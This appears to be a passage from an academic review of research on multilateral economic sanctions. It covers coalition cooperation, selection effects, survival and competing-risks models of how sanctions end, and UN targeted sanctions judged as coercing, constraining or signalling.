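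Repeated encounters can change this if each government copies what its partner did last time. A government that cheats then gets 50 once and nothing afterwards, while one that cooperates gets 30 in every round. Cooperating yields at least as much as cheating if the probability of meeting again is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 20/50, or 40 per cent. Reputation can also sustain cooperation between governments that may never meet again, provided that each is likely enough to know how the other treated its past partners.

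In an early version of the study, Walentek found that both reputation and years of membership in the coordinating organisation predicted multilateral sanctions. In the version published in 2023, a primary sender with a moderate or strong record of commitment was more likely to lead a coalition, but years of membership had no significant effect on their own. They helped mainly when the sender's past commitment was weak. An organisation may therefore be most useful to a government that others have little reason to trust.

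The study measures reputation indirectly, by averaging TIES's ratings of how committed the primary sender seemed in up to five earlier cases. A government can seem very committed when it makes a threat and still abandon its partners a year later. The outcome variable records only whether sanctions were multilateral, so the study helps to explain which governments can assemble a coalition, but those governments may not be good at keeping its members.

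### Would the coalitions have held anyway?

Governments that already agree are more likely to win a mandate from an international organisation, and also more likely to keep their sanctions in place. The mandate could therefore predict success without contributing to it.

Suppose there are ten strong coalitions, each with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, and ten weak ones, each with a 20 per cent chance. An organisation backs eight of the strong coalitions and two of the weak ones, but its support has no effect on their chances. The ten coalitions it backs will succeed 68 per cent of the time on average, and the other ten 32 per cent. A researcher who couldn't see which coalitions were strong might credit the organisation with an improvement of 36 percentage points.

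Drezner's account of how governments seek mandates makes this worry realistic. Primary senders choose the organisation most likely to agree. He notes, for example, that the United States relied on NATO for the bombing of Serbia in 1999 rather than risk failure in the Security Council. Some coalitions remain ad hoc because no suitable organisation would support them. Selection could therefore help to explain both of Drezner's main results, that coalitions with a mandate did well and that those without one did poorly.

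Some evidence points the other way. In Drezner's data, institutional support was more common when a third government helped the target. If such targets are harder to coerce, organisations were taking on difficult cases, and a simple comparison would understate their contribution. Drezner controls for this help in his main regression, but he can't rule out selection because he has no measure of how united the senders were before they asked for a mandate.

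Nooruddin argues that studies of imposed sanctions ignore how governments choose their cases. He estimates two equations together, one for whether a government imposes sanctions and one for whether they succeed, and finds that the two processes are linked. A similar model could have one equation for whether an organisation supports sanctions and another for whether they succeed. To be convincing, it would need a variable that affects success only through the organisation's decision. The rotation of temporary seats on the Security Council might be such a variable, if it sometimes changes a vote for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

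### What the studies agree on

Despite their different data and methods, these studies give little support to the idea that adding senders alone makes sanctions work. In Drezner's regressions, more cooperation among senders was associated with smaller concessions when no organisation was involved. Bapat and Morgan found that the benefit of having partners depended on the issues and on institutions, and in the sensitivity analysis, having several senders had no reliable effect. Across the studies, sanctions tend to do better when they cost the target more, and an organisation's involvement is usually associated with success.

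That last finding is useful to a target deciding whether to hold out, because a mandate suggests that the senders are united even if it has no effect of its own. A primary sender deciding whether to pay for a mandate also needs to know whether organisations hold coalitions together or mainly pick ones that were already strong. Buying reluctant governments' votes may be worth the price in the first case, but in the second it could produce an impressive resolution and leave the coalition as weak as before.

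## Survival analyses of how sanctions end

The regressions on cooperation and success mostly leave out time. A coalition that wins a concession after six months counts the same as one that wins it after twelve years, and sanctions still in force when data collection stops have no final outcome to analyse. Survival analysis deals with both problems. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after treatment, and political scientists use it to study how long sanctions last and what ends them.

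### Survival, hazard and unfinished cases

Let *T* be the length of a sanctions episode in years. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that an episode lasts longer than *t* years:

*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*)

The hazard rate *h*(*t*) is the rate at which sanctions still in force at age *t* come to an end. It equals the speed at which the survival function is falling, divided by its current level:

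*h*(*t*) = −*S*′(*t*) / *S*(*t*)

Survival analyses divide the number of sanctions that end in a year by the number in force at the start of that year, because only sanctions still in force can end. Suppose that 100 embargoes begin together, and that 30 end in the first year and 21 in the second. Only 70 are left at the start of the second year, so the chance of ending is 30 per cent in both years.

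A researcher who knows only a few points on the survival function can still work out the average hazard between two ages, *a* and *b*:

average hazard = [ln *S*(*a*) − ln *S*(*b*)] / (*b* − *a*)

Statisticians call an episode censored if it is still running when the data end. Suppose three embargoes lasted one, two and three years, and two more are still in force after six and ten years. The three finished embargoes lasted two years on average. Counting the other two as if they ended today raises the average to 4.4 years, which is still too low. Survival analysis instead treats six and ten years as minimum durations. The five embargoes have been in force for 22 years in total and three have ended, so the hazard, or rate of ending, is about 0.14 a year. If the hazard is constant, the average embargo will last 22/3, or about 7.3, years.

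### The falling hazard in TIES

Morgan and colleagues report that 49.4 per cent of TIES cases ended within one year, 75 per cent within 2.7 years and 95 per cent within 8.92 years. These figures are enough to calculate how the hazard of ending changes as a case ages.

| Age of the case | Still running at the start | Still running at the end | Average annual hazard | Chance of ending within a year at that hazard |
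|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 year | 100% | 50.6% | 0.68 | 49% |
| 1 to 2.7 years | 50.6% | 25% | 0.41 | 34% |
| 2.7 to 8.92 years | 25% | 5% | 0.26 | 23% |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that sanctions are usually short and that cases like the Cuban embargo are rare. That is true of the TIES dataset as a whole, but it includes so many threats and trade disputes that it is a poor guide to how long political embargoes last. TIES also closes a threat after a year of silence, so some endings that would otherwise fall in the first year are recorded later.

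Leaving out unfinished cases affects the later figures more than the earlier ones. Only 41 cases with a known end date lasted longer than 8.92 years. If those are 5 per cent of all cases with known end dates, about 820 of the 1,412 cases have them. Suppose 100 of the others were sanctions that also lasted more than 8.92 years. Adding them would cut the hazard in the last row from 0.26 to about 0.12, but the first-year hazard only from 0.68 to 0.58. The hazard therefore probably declines more steeply than in the table. For each case without an end date, the 2014 version of TIES gives the last date on which the case was known to be running, which a survival analysis can use as the censoring date.

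### Hardening and sorting

A falling hazard could mean sanctions become harder to end as they age. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* argues that a sender's sunk costs grow over time, which gives its leaders more reason to continue and makes backing down politically riskier. Drezner, however, thinks domestic pressure to backslide grows, and Kimberly Ann Elliott and Gary Hufbauer describe "sanctions fatigue", in which the costs at home attract more attention and governments become less willing to give up trade. If fatigue were the main influence, the hazard would rise with age.

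But the hazard can also fall when each dispute's chance of ending stays constant, because the easier disputes tend to end sooner. Suppose 600 disputes are easy, with a 60 per cent chance of ending each year, and 400 are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. In the first year, 360 easy disputes and 40 hard ones end, which is 40 per cent of the total. Only 240 of the remaining 600 disputes are easy, so 30 per cent end in the second year, and 21 per cent of the rest end in the third. Someone who saw only the totals might think that senders were becoming less willing to lift sanctions.

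A mixture of this kind fits the TIES figures closely. If 55 per cent of cases had a constant hazard of 1.3 a year and the other 45 per cent had a constant hazard of 0.25, 50 per cent would end within one year, 75 per cent within 2.7 years and 95 per cent within 8.92. Hardening could produce the same numbers, so we can't tell from the TIES durations alone which explanation is right.

If sanctions harden with time, a government trying to hold a coalition together should spend heavily on side payments in the first two years, because a coalition that survives that period will become more stable. If the risk of sanctions ending declines only because weak coalitions fail first, a coalition that lasts two years was probably strong from the start, and paying a weak one to last that long would not make it stronger.

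### Drezner's duration model

Drezner used a survival model of 112 HSE episodes, with durations updated to 1995, to test his two bargaining explanations for why coalitions fail. These explanations predict longer episodes when more senders cooperate and when sovereignty is at stake.

Drezner uses a Weibull model, in which the hazard is proportional to *t*<sup>1/σ − 1</sup>, where *t* is the episode's age. The hazard falls with age if σ is greater than 1, rises if it is less than 1, and stays constant if it equals 1. The coefficients apply to the logarithm of an episode's length, so a coefficient of −0.526, for example, multiplies the expected length by e<sup>−0.526</sup>, or 0.59, a 41% reduction.

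| Variable | Coefficient | *t*-statistic | Implied change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier prior relations (per step on a three-point scale) | −0.526 | −3.18 | 41% shorter |
| Target turns away from the sender (per step) | 0.727 | 1.86 | 107% longer |
| Support from an international organisation | 0.479 | 1.05 | 61% longer |
| Cooperation among senders (per step) | 0.007 | 0.04 | 1% longer |
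| Dispute over sovereignty | −0.128 | −0.50 | 12% shorter |
| Outside help for the target | 0.287 | 0.91 | 33% longer |
| Target's domestic stability (per step) | −0.211 | −1.35 | 19% shorter |

Only prior relations had a statistically significant effect. Sanctions between states on cordial terms lasted about a third as long as sanctions between antagonists. This fits Drezner's theory of conflict expectations, in which rivals settle into long deadlocks. The results supported neither bargaining explanation.

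The result for organisations is much less informative. Its margin of error is so wide that an organisation's support could shorten an episode by a third or make it nearly four times as long.

Drezner's estimate of σ was 1.015, so close to 1 that the hazard falls by only about 3 per cent between the first and tenth years. This is evidence against strong hardening, which may account for even less than that 3 per cent, because any sorting that the model's variables failed to capture would also make the hazard appear to fall. However, HSE measures length in whole years, which hides most of what happens in the first year, and a Weibull model can't represent a hazard that falls and then rises. Still, HSE contains few threats or trade disputes, so it is reasonable to suspect that such cases cause much of the decline in TIES.

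The model also treats all endings alike. This is a serious problem for a study of organisations because, according to Drezner's own theory, an organisation should make senders less likely to give up, which lengthens sanctions, and targets more likely to concede, which shortens them.

Suppose an ad hoc coalition gives up at a rate of 0.20 per year and its target concedes at a rate of 0.05 per year, while the two rates are reversed for a coalition backed by an organisation. The total hazard is 0.25 per year in both cases, so both kinds of sanctions last four years on average. But the ad hoc coalition wins 20 per cent of the time, while the coalition backed by an organisation wins 80 per cent of the time. The organisation's effect would not appear in a model of duration alone.

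### Institutions, leaders and interest groups

Several other studies from around this time examined politics within the governments involved. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, sort this research into explanations that concern the sender and those that concern the target. Sean Bolks and Dina Al-Sowayel, in *How Long Do Economic Sanctions Last?* (2000), found that sanctions lasted longer when the target's political authority was centralised. One likely reason is that a ruler who controls the country's resources can shift the losses onto people who have no say in policy.

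Han Dorussen and Jongryn Mo (2001) argued that a sender can strengthen its bargaining position by involving its own public or interest groups in the decision, because the target then knows that the sender would face political penalties at home for backing down. These penalties, known as audience costs, can help a sender win quickly, but they also make the sanctions harder to lift if the target refuses to yield and can keep the sender in a failed policy. Their effect is therefore hard to judge from the average length of sanctions. Dorussen and Mo also argued that duration depends on the issue at stake and on how large a concession the sender demands.

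Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam (2004) analysed 47 sanctions events with 272 observations and found that a change of leader was strongly related to the end of sanctions only in non-democracies. This may be because a new autocrat often relies on different supporters from his predecessor, while a new democratic leader answers to much the same electorate. The Soviet sanctions on Yugoslavia, which Stalin began and his successors lifted, fit this pattern. But the sample is small, and only some of the 47 events can have involved a new leader in a non-democracy, so a few cases may strongly influence the result.

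Valentin Krustev and Clifton Morgan (2011) allowed the causes of an ending to vary with how long the sanctions had lasted. As *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Caetano, Galego and Caleiro, 2023) summarises their argument, bargaining between the governments explains most short episodes but matters less as time passes. In long episodes, the costs of sanctions gradually rearrange domestic politics, and the ending depends on which groups gain or lose influence.

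This suggests a third explanation for the falling hazard, besides hardening and sorting. Sanctions that bargaining can settle end early, and the rest end through a slower process. If Krustev and Morgan are right, a coalition in its tenth year has little to gain from restating its threat. Its prospects depend more on who has profited from the sanctions in the target country and who has lost money from them in the coalition's own countries.

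### Separating concession from capitulation

A competing-risks model gives each kind of ending its own hazard. Let *h*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) be the rate at which targets acquiesce and *h*<sub>C</sub>(*t*) the rate at which senders capitulate. If these are the only two endings, the total hazard is their sum:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *h*<sub>C</sub>(*t*)

If both rates are constant, the probability that an episode eventually ends in acquiescence is *h*<sub>A</sub> / (*h*<sub>A</sub> + *h*<sub>C</sub>). A variable can raise one rate and lower the other, and the model will show both effects.

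Attia and colleagues applied this method to a dataset of sender–target pairs. They found that targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak or their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to capitulate when they were politically aligned with the target or when the sender's leadership changed.

In his duration model, Drezner found that sanctions between friendly states end sooner, which his theory attributes to friendly targets conceding. Attia and colleagues' result on alignment suggests that at least some of these episodes are short because a sender on good terms with the target gives up. Both may happen, but a short episode between friends is not in itself evidence of success. In a coalition, the members closest to the target are probably the ones to monitor for early withdrawal.

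Their result on leaders also seems to conflict with McGillivray and Stam's, since it comes from sanctions imposed by the European Union and the United States, where leaders change through elections. Treating the two endings as one could explain the difference. If a new president raises the rate of capitulation from 0.05 to 0.10 but lowers the rate of compliance from 0.15 to 0.10, perhaps because the target now expects to be let off, the total stays at 0.20, and a model with a single kind of ending would show no effect from elections.

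Caetano and colleagues covered many more senders. They took 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018 from the GSDB, including those imposed by the UN, by coalitions and by individual states other than the United States. Because the GSDB records time in years, they used a discrete model in which each sanction has one observation for every year it is in force. In each year it can continue, end through compliance (*j* = 1) or end through capitulation (*j* = 2). The probability of ending *j* is

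*h*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) = exp(γ<sub>j</sub>(*t*) + *x*β<sub>j</sub>) / [1 + exp(γ<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *x*β<sub>1</sub>) + exp(γ<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + *x*β<sub>2</sub>)]

Here γ<sub>j</sub>(*t*) is the effect of the sanction's age on ending *j*, *x* stands for the sanction's characteristics, such as its sender and objective, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how those characteristics affect ending *j*. The 1 in the denominator accounts for the possibility that the sanction continues.

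By 2018, 362 of the sanctions had ended, 76 per cent of them through compliance. The data contain 2,459 yearly observations, so about 15 per cent of the sanctions in force ended in an average year. About 11 per cent of those in force ended through compliance and 3.5 per cent through capitulation.

The table below converts the coefficients for different senders into ratios. Each ratio compares a sender's odds of an ending, rather than another year of sanctions, with the odds for a single state other than the United States. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

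| Sender | Target compliance | Sender capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49* | 0.35* |
| European Union | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| United Nations | 0.69 | 0.15* |
| Coalition of states | 0.69 | 1.55 |

The last two rows are the best evidence in these studies on whether organisations make sanctions more durable. Coalitions were not significantly more likely than single states to capitulate, but the UN was much less likely to. The UN's ratio is about a tenth of the coalitions', a large gap compared with the margin of error on either estimate.

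This supports Drezner's view that organisations prevent backsliding, but it doesn't show that they do so by reassuring members. Ending UN sanctions often requires a Security Council vote that any permanent member can veto, so the sanctions may remain in place after most governments have lost interest. The sample includes only 48 UN sanctions, of which 30 had ended. Drezner's theory also predicts that UN backing makes targets give in faster, and there is no sign that it did.

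Caetano and colleagues say that both endings become less likely as sanctions age, but their estimates show a clear decline only for capitulation. The odds that a sender would capitulate were 5.5 times as high in the first two years as after the eighth, and 3.3 times as high in the third and fourth. The odds of compliance were lowest between the fifth and eighth years and then recovered. These results count against the idea that fatigue builds up steadily, which should have made capitulation more common with age. They are compatible with hardening, but also with sorting, since the least committed senders may quit first.

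Compliance was also more likely when the sender wanted to promote democracy or end a war, and less likely when it wanted to change the target's regime. The odds that a sender would capitulate were more than three times as high when it imposed only trade sanctions as when it combined several types. Yet targets also complied more often when senders used a single type of sanction, including financial sanctions, than when they combined types. Governments probably add measures in their hardest disputes, so these results don't show that adding a second type of sanction makes the first less effective. Jin Mun Jeong had asked in 2019 whether the type of sanction, particularly the suspension of foreign aid, affects how long sanctions last, which few researchers had studied.

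Attia and colleagues found that economic weakness in the target makes compliance more likely. Caetano and colleagues found no significant effect of income per head on compliance, but found that senders were less likely to capitulate to richer targets. Caetano and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to their choice of senders, variables and years. Economic health also differs from income per head, since a rich country can be in a deep recession.

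### How many endings are victories

The compliance rate of 76 per cent is far higher than the success rates in older studies because Caetano and colleagues defined compliance generously. They included total success, partial success and negotiated settlements, and counted only outright failures as capitulation. Attia and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the almost 400 cases in the IST dataset ended with the target's complete acquiescence.

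The broad definition counts a weak settlement as compliance even when the sender accepted it out of fatigue. In a study that uses this definition, some causes of fatigue will therefore appear to be causes of success. The estimated capitulation rate of 3.5 per cent a year excludes these settlements, so it is better understood as the rate at which senders openly concede defeat than as the rate at which they give up in any form.

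Most sanctions eventually end. In *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, Attia and Grauvogel (2023) count 399 cases that were in place in 1990 or began later, and senders had lifted more than 73 per cent of them by 2018. This contradicts The Loop's claim that termination is rare. Ending sanctions may well be politically difficult, but governments do it regularly, often without having got everything they wanted.

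### Length as a cause of failure

Many studies have found that longer sanctions are less likely to succeed. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combined the results of 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018, including 77 estimates of the effect of duration. The duration estimates averaged −0.44 but ranged from −1.94 to 0.49.

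Part of the average may come from publication bias. If journals prefer significant results, a small and imprecise study will be published mainly when it happens to find a large effect. Demena and van Bergeijk tested for this with the equation

*t*<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>0</sub>(1/SE<sub>i</sub>) + error

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the *t*-statistic of an estimate and SE<sub>i</sub> its standard error. β<sub>1</sub> measures the bias, and β<sub>0</sub> the effect that remains after removing it. They then added variables for each study's data and methods. The bias in the duration results was modest.

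The two main estimates of the remaining effect are very different, though both are statistically significant. The first, −0.948, is for a hypothetical study with none of the features controlled for, such as the use of HSE data or a logit model. The "best practice" estimate, for a study with the features most common in this research and some markers of quality, is only −0.012.

Suppose that both estimates are logit coefficients for one extra year of sanctions. The first would then reduce the odds of success by 61 per cent a year, and the second by about 1 per cent. At the second rate, ten extra years would lower a success rate of 34 per cent to about 31 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and the coefficients may not be in the same units. Still, the smaller estimate gives little reason to think that the length of sanctions strongly predicts their success.

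A link between duration and failure doesn't support Demena and van Bergeijk's conclusion that sanctions should be swift and unexpected. Duration measures how long sanctions stayed in force, not how quickly or unexpectedly the sender imposed them. Senders usually lift sanctions once the target complies, so duration is also partly a result of success, and ending a failing embargo sooner would not make it succeed.

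### Endings that take years

All these models need a date on which sanctions ended. Grauvogel and Attia object that many sanctions have no such date, because senders ease them, leave them alone for a while and sometimes tighten them again. The Obama administration began to lift restrictions on Cuba in 2014, and the Trump administration announced new ones in 2017. The EU lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them on the same grounds. UN measures against Libya were dormant for years before the Security Council formally removed them.

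Their study of Zimbabwe shows how much the measured duration of sanctions depends on the end date chosen. The EU imposed sanctions in 2002 over human rights violations. After President Robert Mugabe's government and the main opposition parties agreed to share power, the EU began taking people and companies off its sanctions list in 2010. It suspended its restrictions on aid in 2012. After Zimbabwe adopted a new constitution in 2013, the EU suspended most of the remaining measures but kept those against Mugabe and his wife. A researcher could reasonably record a duration of eight, ten or eleven years, or treat the case as censored.

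The type of ending is just as unclear. Mugabe's government had made real concessions, but the European Parliament was questioning further relief in early 2013 while EU governments were granting it. The EU and the United States lifted their measures at different times, so the coalition had no single end date. A survival model that dates the ending from when the last sender lifts its measures will not show that the coalition was shrinking in the years before.

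Grauvogel and Attia add that lifting sanctions signals that the sender no longer treats the target as an outcast. Some governments resist sending that signal even when ending the sanctions would benefit them economically, and Grauvogel and Attia give American policy towards Iran as an example. This resistance could keep sanctions in force long after the material reasons for them have gone, which would be hard to explain with models based on economic costs.

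Survival analysis is still useful despite this objection, because a multi-state model can let sanctions move back and forth between full force, partial relief and suspension, with a separate hazard for each move. Such a model requires a dated record of every change, which most datasets lack. The IST dataset is an improvement because its compilers worked from official documents and recorded gradual changes.

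Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions lasted significantly longer when senders changed their goals or invested in monitoring, and ended sooner when senders stated clearly what the target had to do. Monitoring may help a coalition last by exposing cheats, or senders may pay for it only when they already expect a long dispute. Similarly, clear requirements may make it easier for a target to comply, or senders may find them easier to write when they are asking for something small.

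## Coercing, constraining and signalling: UN sanctions judged by aim

Survival analyses classify the endings of sanctions by whether the target gave in or the sender gave up. This distinction makes sense only if the sender demanded something, and some senders don't. They may want to keep money or weapons away from the target, or to show that it has broken a rule, and neither purpose requires the target to change its mind.

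Giumelli's *Coercing, Constraining and Signalling* (2011) sorts sanctions by the three purposes in its title. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars and officials, adapted his scheme to judge UN sanctions. Its directors, Thomas Biersteker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Sue Eckert of Brown University, explained the method with Marcos Tourinho in the consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012).

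### A test for each aim

Coercive sanctions are meant to change the target's choice, and they work if the target does what the senders demanded. Constraining sanctions are meant to deny the target the means for an activity, such as money, arms or expertise. They work if the activity becomes more expensive, slower or less frequent, even if the target's goals don't change. Signalling sanctions are meant to affirm a norm, and they work if the senders state the norm clearly and other states come to treat the target as having broken it.

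For example, the Security Council might ban the sale of aircraft parts to a government that is bombing its own towns. If the government grounds its planes to get the ban lifted, the ban has coerced it. If it wants to keep bombing but runs out of parts, the ban has constrained it. If neighbouring states stop receiving its ministers, the ban has sent a signal.

A signal may also be meant for someone other than the target. In *How and when do sanctions work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk give the example of governments tempted to copy the target's policy. They also say the European Union imposed sanctions on Iran partly to discourage its own allies from using force.

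### How the Consortium scored UN sanctions

The Consortium studied targeted sanctions, which fall on particular people, companies, goods or regions rather than on a whole economy. All the sanctions the UN has imposed since 1994 have been targeted. A UN regime, meaning the measures against one country or group, can last for decades and change completely in that time. The sanctions on Somalia began in January 1992, and twenty years later they had a different purpose and different targets.

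The researchers therefore split each regime into episodes, periods in which its purposes, targets and context stayed the same. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports results for 63 episodes from 23 regimes.

For each aim, researchers gave an episode a mark from 1 to 5 for its outcome.

| Aim | Outcome of 1 | Outcome of 4 | Outcome of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercing | The target ignores the resolution | It meets most of the demands, perhaps on different terms | It meets all the main demands |
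| Constraining | No noticeable constraint | Higher costs and minor changes of strategy | Much higher costs and real difficulty in carrying on |
| Signalling | No norm stated, or no stigma | Norm stated and target strongly stigmatised | Norm clearly stated and target fully stigmatised or isolated |

They then scored the contribution of UN sanctions from 0 to 5. A 0 means sanctions strengthened the target, a 3 that they reinforced other measures, and a 5 that they were the most important cause of the outcome. An episode counts as effective at an aim only if it scores at least 4 for outcome and at least 3 for contribution.

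The UN sanctions on Libya scored a 4 for coercion. In April 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, and it later paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The sanctions did not score a 5 because Libya had not met the exact terms of the original resolutions.

### Why coercion has the lowest rate

| Aim | Effective episodes | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
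| Coercing | 5 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constraining | 16 | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signalling | 17 | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Altogether, 38 of 175 attempts (22 per cent) were effective. Biersteker warns that this average overstates the success of sanctions because it gives signalling the same weight as coercion, although coercion is much harder. He finds that coercion was the main purpose of nearly 60 per cent of the resolutions. If we give coercion a weight of 60 per cent and the other aims a combined 40 per cent, the average falls to about 17 per cent.

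Coercion has the lowest success rate partly because it has the hardest test to meet. It succeeds only if the target does something it has already refused to do, whereas a constraint can score 4 just by raising the target's costs and forcing minor changes of strategy. A signal's success depends largely on what the senders say and how other states respond.

The UN also tends to sanction targets that are hard to persuade. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that groups fighting for a religious or political cause will endure severe hardship, because giving in would undermine their reason for existing. Leaders who fear they would be killed if they complied may gamble that nobody will enforce the sanctions.

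The selection effect probably lowers the rate further. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that the threat of sanctions helped persuade President Saleh of Yemen to step down in 2012 and President Kiir of South Sudan to sign a peace agreement in 2015. Because a threat can change a leader's mind but can't cut off his supply of weapons, a dataset of imposed sanctions misses more successes at coercion than at constraint.

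A sanctions episode can fail at one aim and achieve another. From 1999 to 2002 the UN wanted the Angolan rebel group UNITA to stop fighting, and it also wanted to reduce the group's resources and foreign support. UN experts publicly named neighbouring heads of state who were undermining the sanctions, and the Consortium gave the episode a 5 for signalling. The sanctions isolated UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, but did not persuade him to make peace. UNITA agreed to a truce only after he had died in a military offensive against the group.

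### How the aim changes the meaning of time

The value of coercive sanctions comes mainly from the concession they win, so each year without one counts against them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40 per cent of successes in changing a target's behaviour came in the first year, while over 60 per cent of failures lasted more than three years. Success can still come late, as when Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects seven years after the UN first imposed sanctions on it in 1992.

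A constraint is useful only while it is in force. Once it is lifted, the target regains access to the goods, so a short constraint achieves little unless the danger is also brief. But a signal may be complete on the day the Council votes.

A simple model shows when a sender should continue. Let *k* be the sender's yearly cost, *B* the value of a concession, *h*(*t*) the chance of winning it in year *t*, and *b*(*t*) the value of denying the target its supplies for that year. Leaving aside reputation and any chance of better prospects later, the sender should continue as long as

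coercion: *h*(*t*)*B* > *k*

constraint: *b*(*t*) > *k*

If *k* is 5 and *B* is 100, coercion is worth continuing while the yearly chance of success is above 5 per cent. If that chance starts at 20 per cent and falls to 3 per cent by the eighth year, the sender should have stopped by then. A constraint worth 8 a year is worth keeping while it holds that value, even if the target never concedes. It should end when the danger passes, or when the target has found enough substitutes to bring *b* below 5. A signal worth 20 on the first day brings only costs in later years, unless lifting the sanctions would suggest approval.

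The aims therefore require different things of a coalition. A coercive coalition can dissolve once the target has conceded, but a constraining one has to last as long as the danger does. A signalling coalition may need to agree only once. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's early results fit this fairly well. Effective signals tended to have unanimous votes and few reservations from the Council's permanent members, but effective coercion required neither. Every effective constraint had a sanctions committee, and effective constraints more often had expert panels and member-state reports. The Consortium stresses that these are only correlations.

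### Al-Qaeda

The UN's sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban changed aim while they were in force. In 1999 the Security Council demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. Judged as coercion, the sanctions were failing for as long as he stayed there.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council made no specific demands of al-Qaeda's leaders, so they had nothing to comply with. A survival analysis of compliance would therefore show none in the episode that ran from September 2001 to June 2011. The sanctions were meant to keep money and other resources from the group, and Biersteker judges that they did. He found that al-Qaeda almost completely stopped moving funds across borders through formal financial institutions after 2001, and that the next episode was still constraining the group in 2014. If the Council had lifted the asset freeze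 in 2005, the group could have tried to use banks again.

The Council sent part of its signal when it voted and more specific parts later. By listing particular Islamic charities, for instance, it warned donors to check where their money was going.

Most of the evidence that sanctions constrained al-Qaeda comes from the UN's own monitoring team, and it is stronger for the group's access to banks than for its total resources. A group that can't use banks may still carry cash or use informal money transfers. The Consortium often found targets doing this even where it rated constraint as effective. The United States and its allies were also fighting al-Qaeda, so its weakening can't be attributed to sanctions alone. The regime was partly coercive too, because people on the list could ask to be removed by showing that they had changed their behaviour.

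### Objections to the ratings

The Consortium concedes that its database represents "thousands of semi-subjective judgments". Its revisions show how much these judgments matter. The 2012 guide covered 56 episodes and put the effectiveness rate at 13 per cent for coercion, 42 per cent for constraint and 43 per cent for signalling. By 2015 the Consortium had seven more episodes, but the number of effective constraints had fallen from 22 to 16 and the number of effective signals from 24 to 17. New cases alone can't reduce a count, so the researchers must have changed some ratings or redrawn some episodes. They had called the early figures preliminary, however, and coercion had the lowest effectiveness rate both times.

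It is also hard to know what the sanctions contributed, because they were rarely used alone. In the 2015 data, diplomacy accompanied 97 per cent of episodes, regional sanctions 77 per cent and military force 55 per cent. Adam Roberts of Oxford University, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016), thinks very few successes can definitely be credited to sanctions alone.

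The Consortium's answer is its contribution score. To assign it, researchers listed the other measures in use and looked for signs that the target had felt the sanctions. Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, complained in 2003 that his country could not export even a toothpick. His complaint is useful evidence that the timber ban was hurting, though a leader losing a war has good reason to blame foreigners. A contribution score of 3 means only that sanctions reinforced other measures, so a critic like Pape would reject many of these successes.

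The aims also overlap. Cutting off a rebel group's arms supply may constrain it and, by weakening it on the battlefield, push it towards a settlement. Biersteker and van Bergeijk accept that the aims are connected but would still assess each one separately. That is reasonable, but it means one event can raise the scores for two aims. The 175 attempts come from only 63 episodes, so they are not 175 independent tests.

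A more political objection is that a government whose demands are not met can later claim that it only ever wanted to constrain the target or send a message. Biersteker and van Bergeijk are right that sanctions which fail to coerce are not necessarily a failure of policy, but their point also gives such a government an easy excuse.

The best protection is to establish the aim before looking at the result. Biersteker identified the main purpose of sanctions from the text of the resolutions, and Giumelli argues in an article on EU sanctions that success depends on whether they achieved the results expected of them. This works less well for signalling. The Consortium treats every UN episode as sending a signal, so a government can almost always claim that it meant to send one.

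### Too many purposes

*What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner 2026) divides the aims slightly differently, into deterrence, coercion and denial, and describes "too many purposes" as an old problem of American sanctions. *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (Drezner 2024) explains that a coercive sender must credibly commit both to imposing sanctions if the target refuses and to lifting them if it gives in. A sender that also wants to weaken the target has a reason to keep the sanctions in place even after it gives in. Drezner's examples are Iraq in the 1990s and Iran after 2018, where the senders made long lists of demands while hoping for regime change.

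Members of the same coalition may have different aims. Suppose sanctions will do 100 units of harm to a target, and meeting the coalition's demand would do 60. If every member would lift its sanctions in return, the target should give in. But if the members responsible for half the harm want to keep the target weak whatever it does, giving in would avoid only 50 units, so the target should refuse. The members that wanted a deal then have to keep paying for sanctions that their partners have made useless for coercion.

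Drezner argues that denial is rarely possible, because it requires comprehensive cooperation and outlaws ordinary trade, which increases the incentive to cheat. For financial coercion, he considers broad cooperation helpful but not essential. His slides state these claims without a statistical test. For example, a target might need 200 specialised pumps a year, which any one of ten countries could supply in full. If nine impose a ban and the tenth doubles its price, the target pays twice as much, which may help to coerce it, but it still gets every pump. Denial fails because one country stayed out, and that country makes a large profit. Drezner allows a partial exception for goods with a monopoly supplier, such as some advanced military technology.

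This seems to conflict with the Consortium's finding that constraint succeeds almost three times as often as coercion. The findings differ partly because the Consortium counts a constraint as effective if it raises the target's costs enough, while denial in Drezner's sense means the target can't get the goods. The type of target matters too. UN sanctions effectively constrained their targets in two thirds of the counter-terrorism episodes, but in none of the seven episodes on Iran's and North Korea's weapons programmes.

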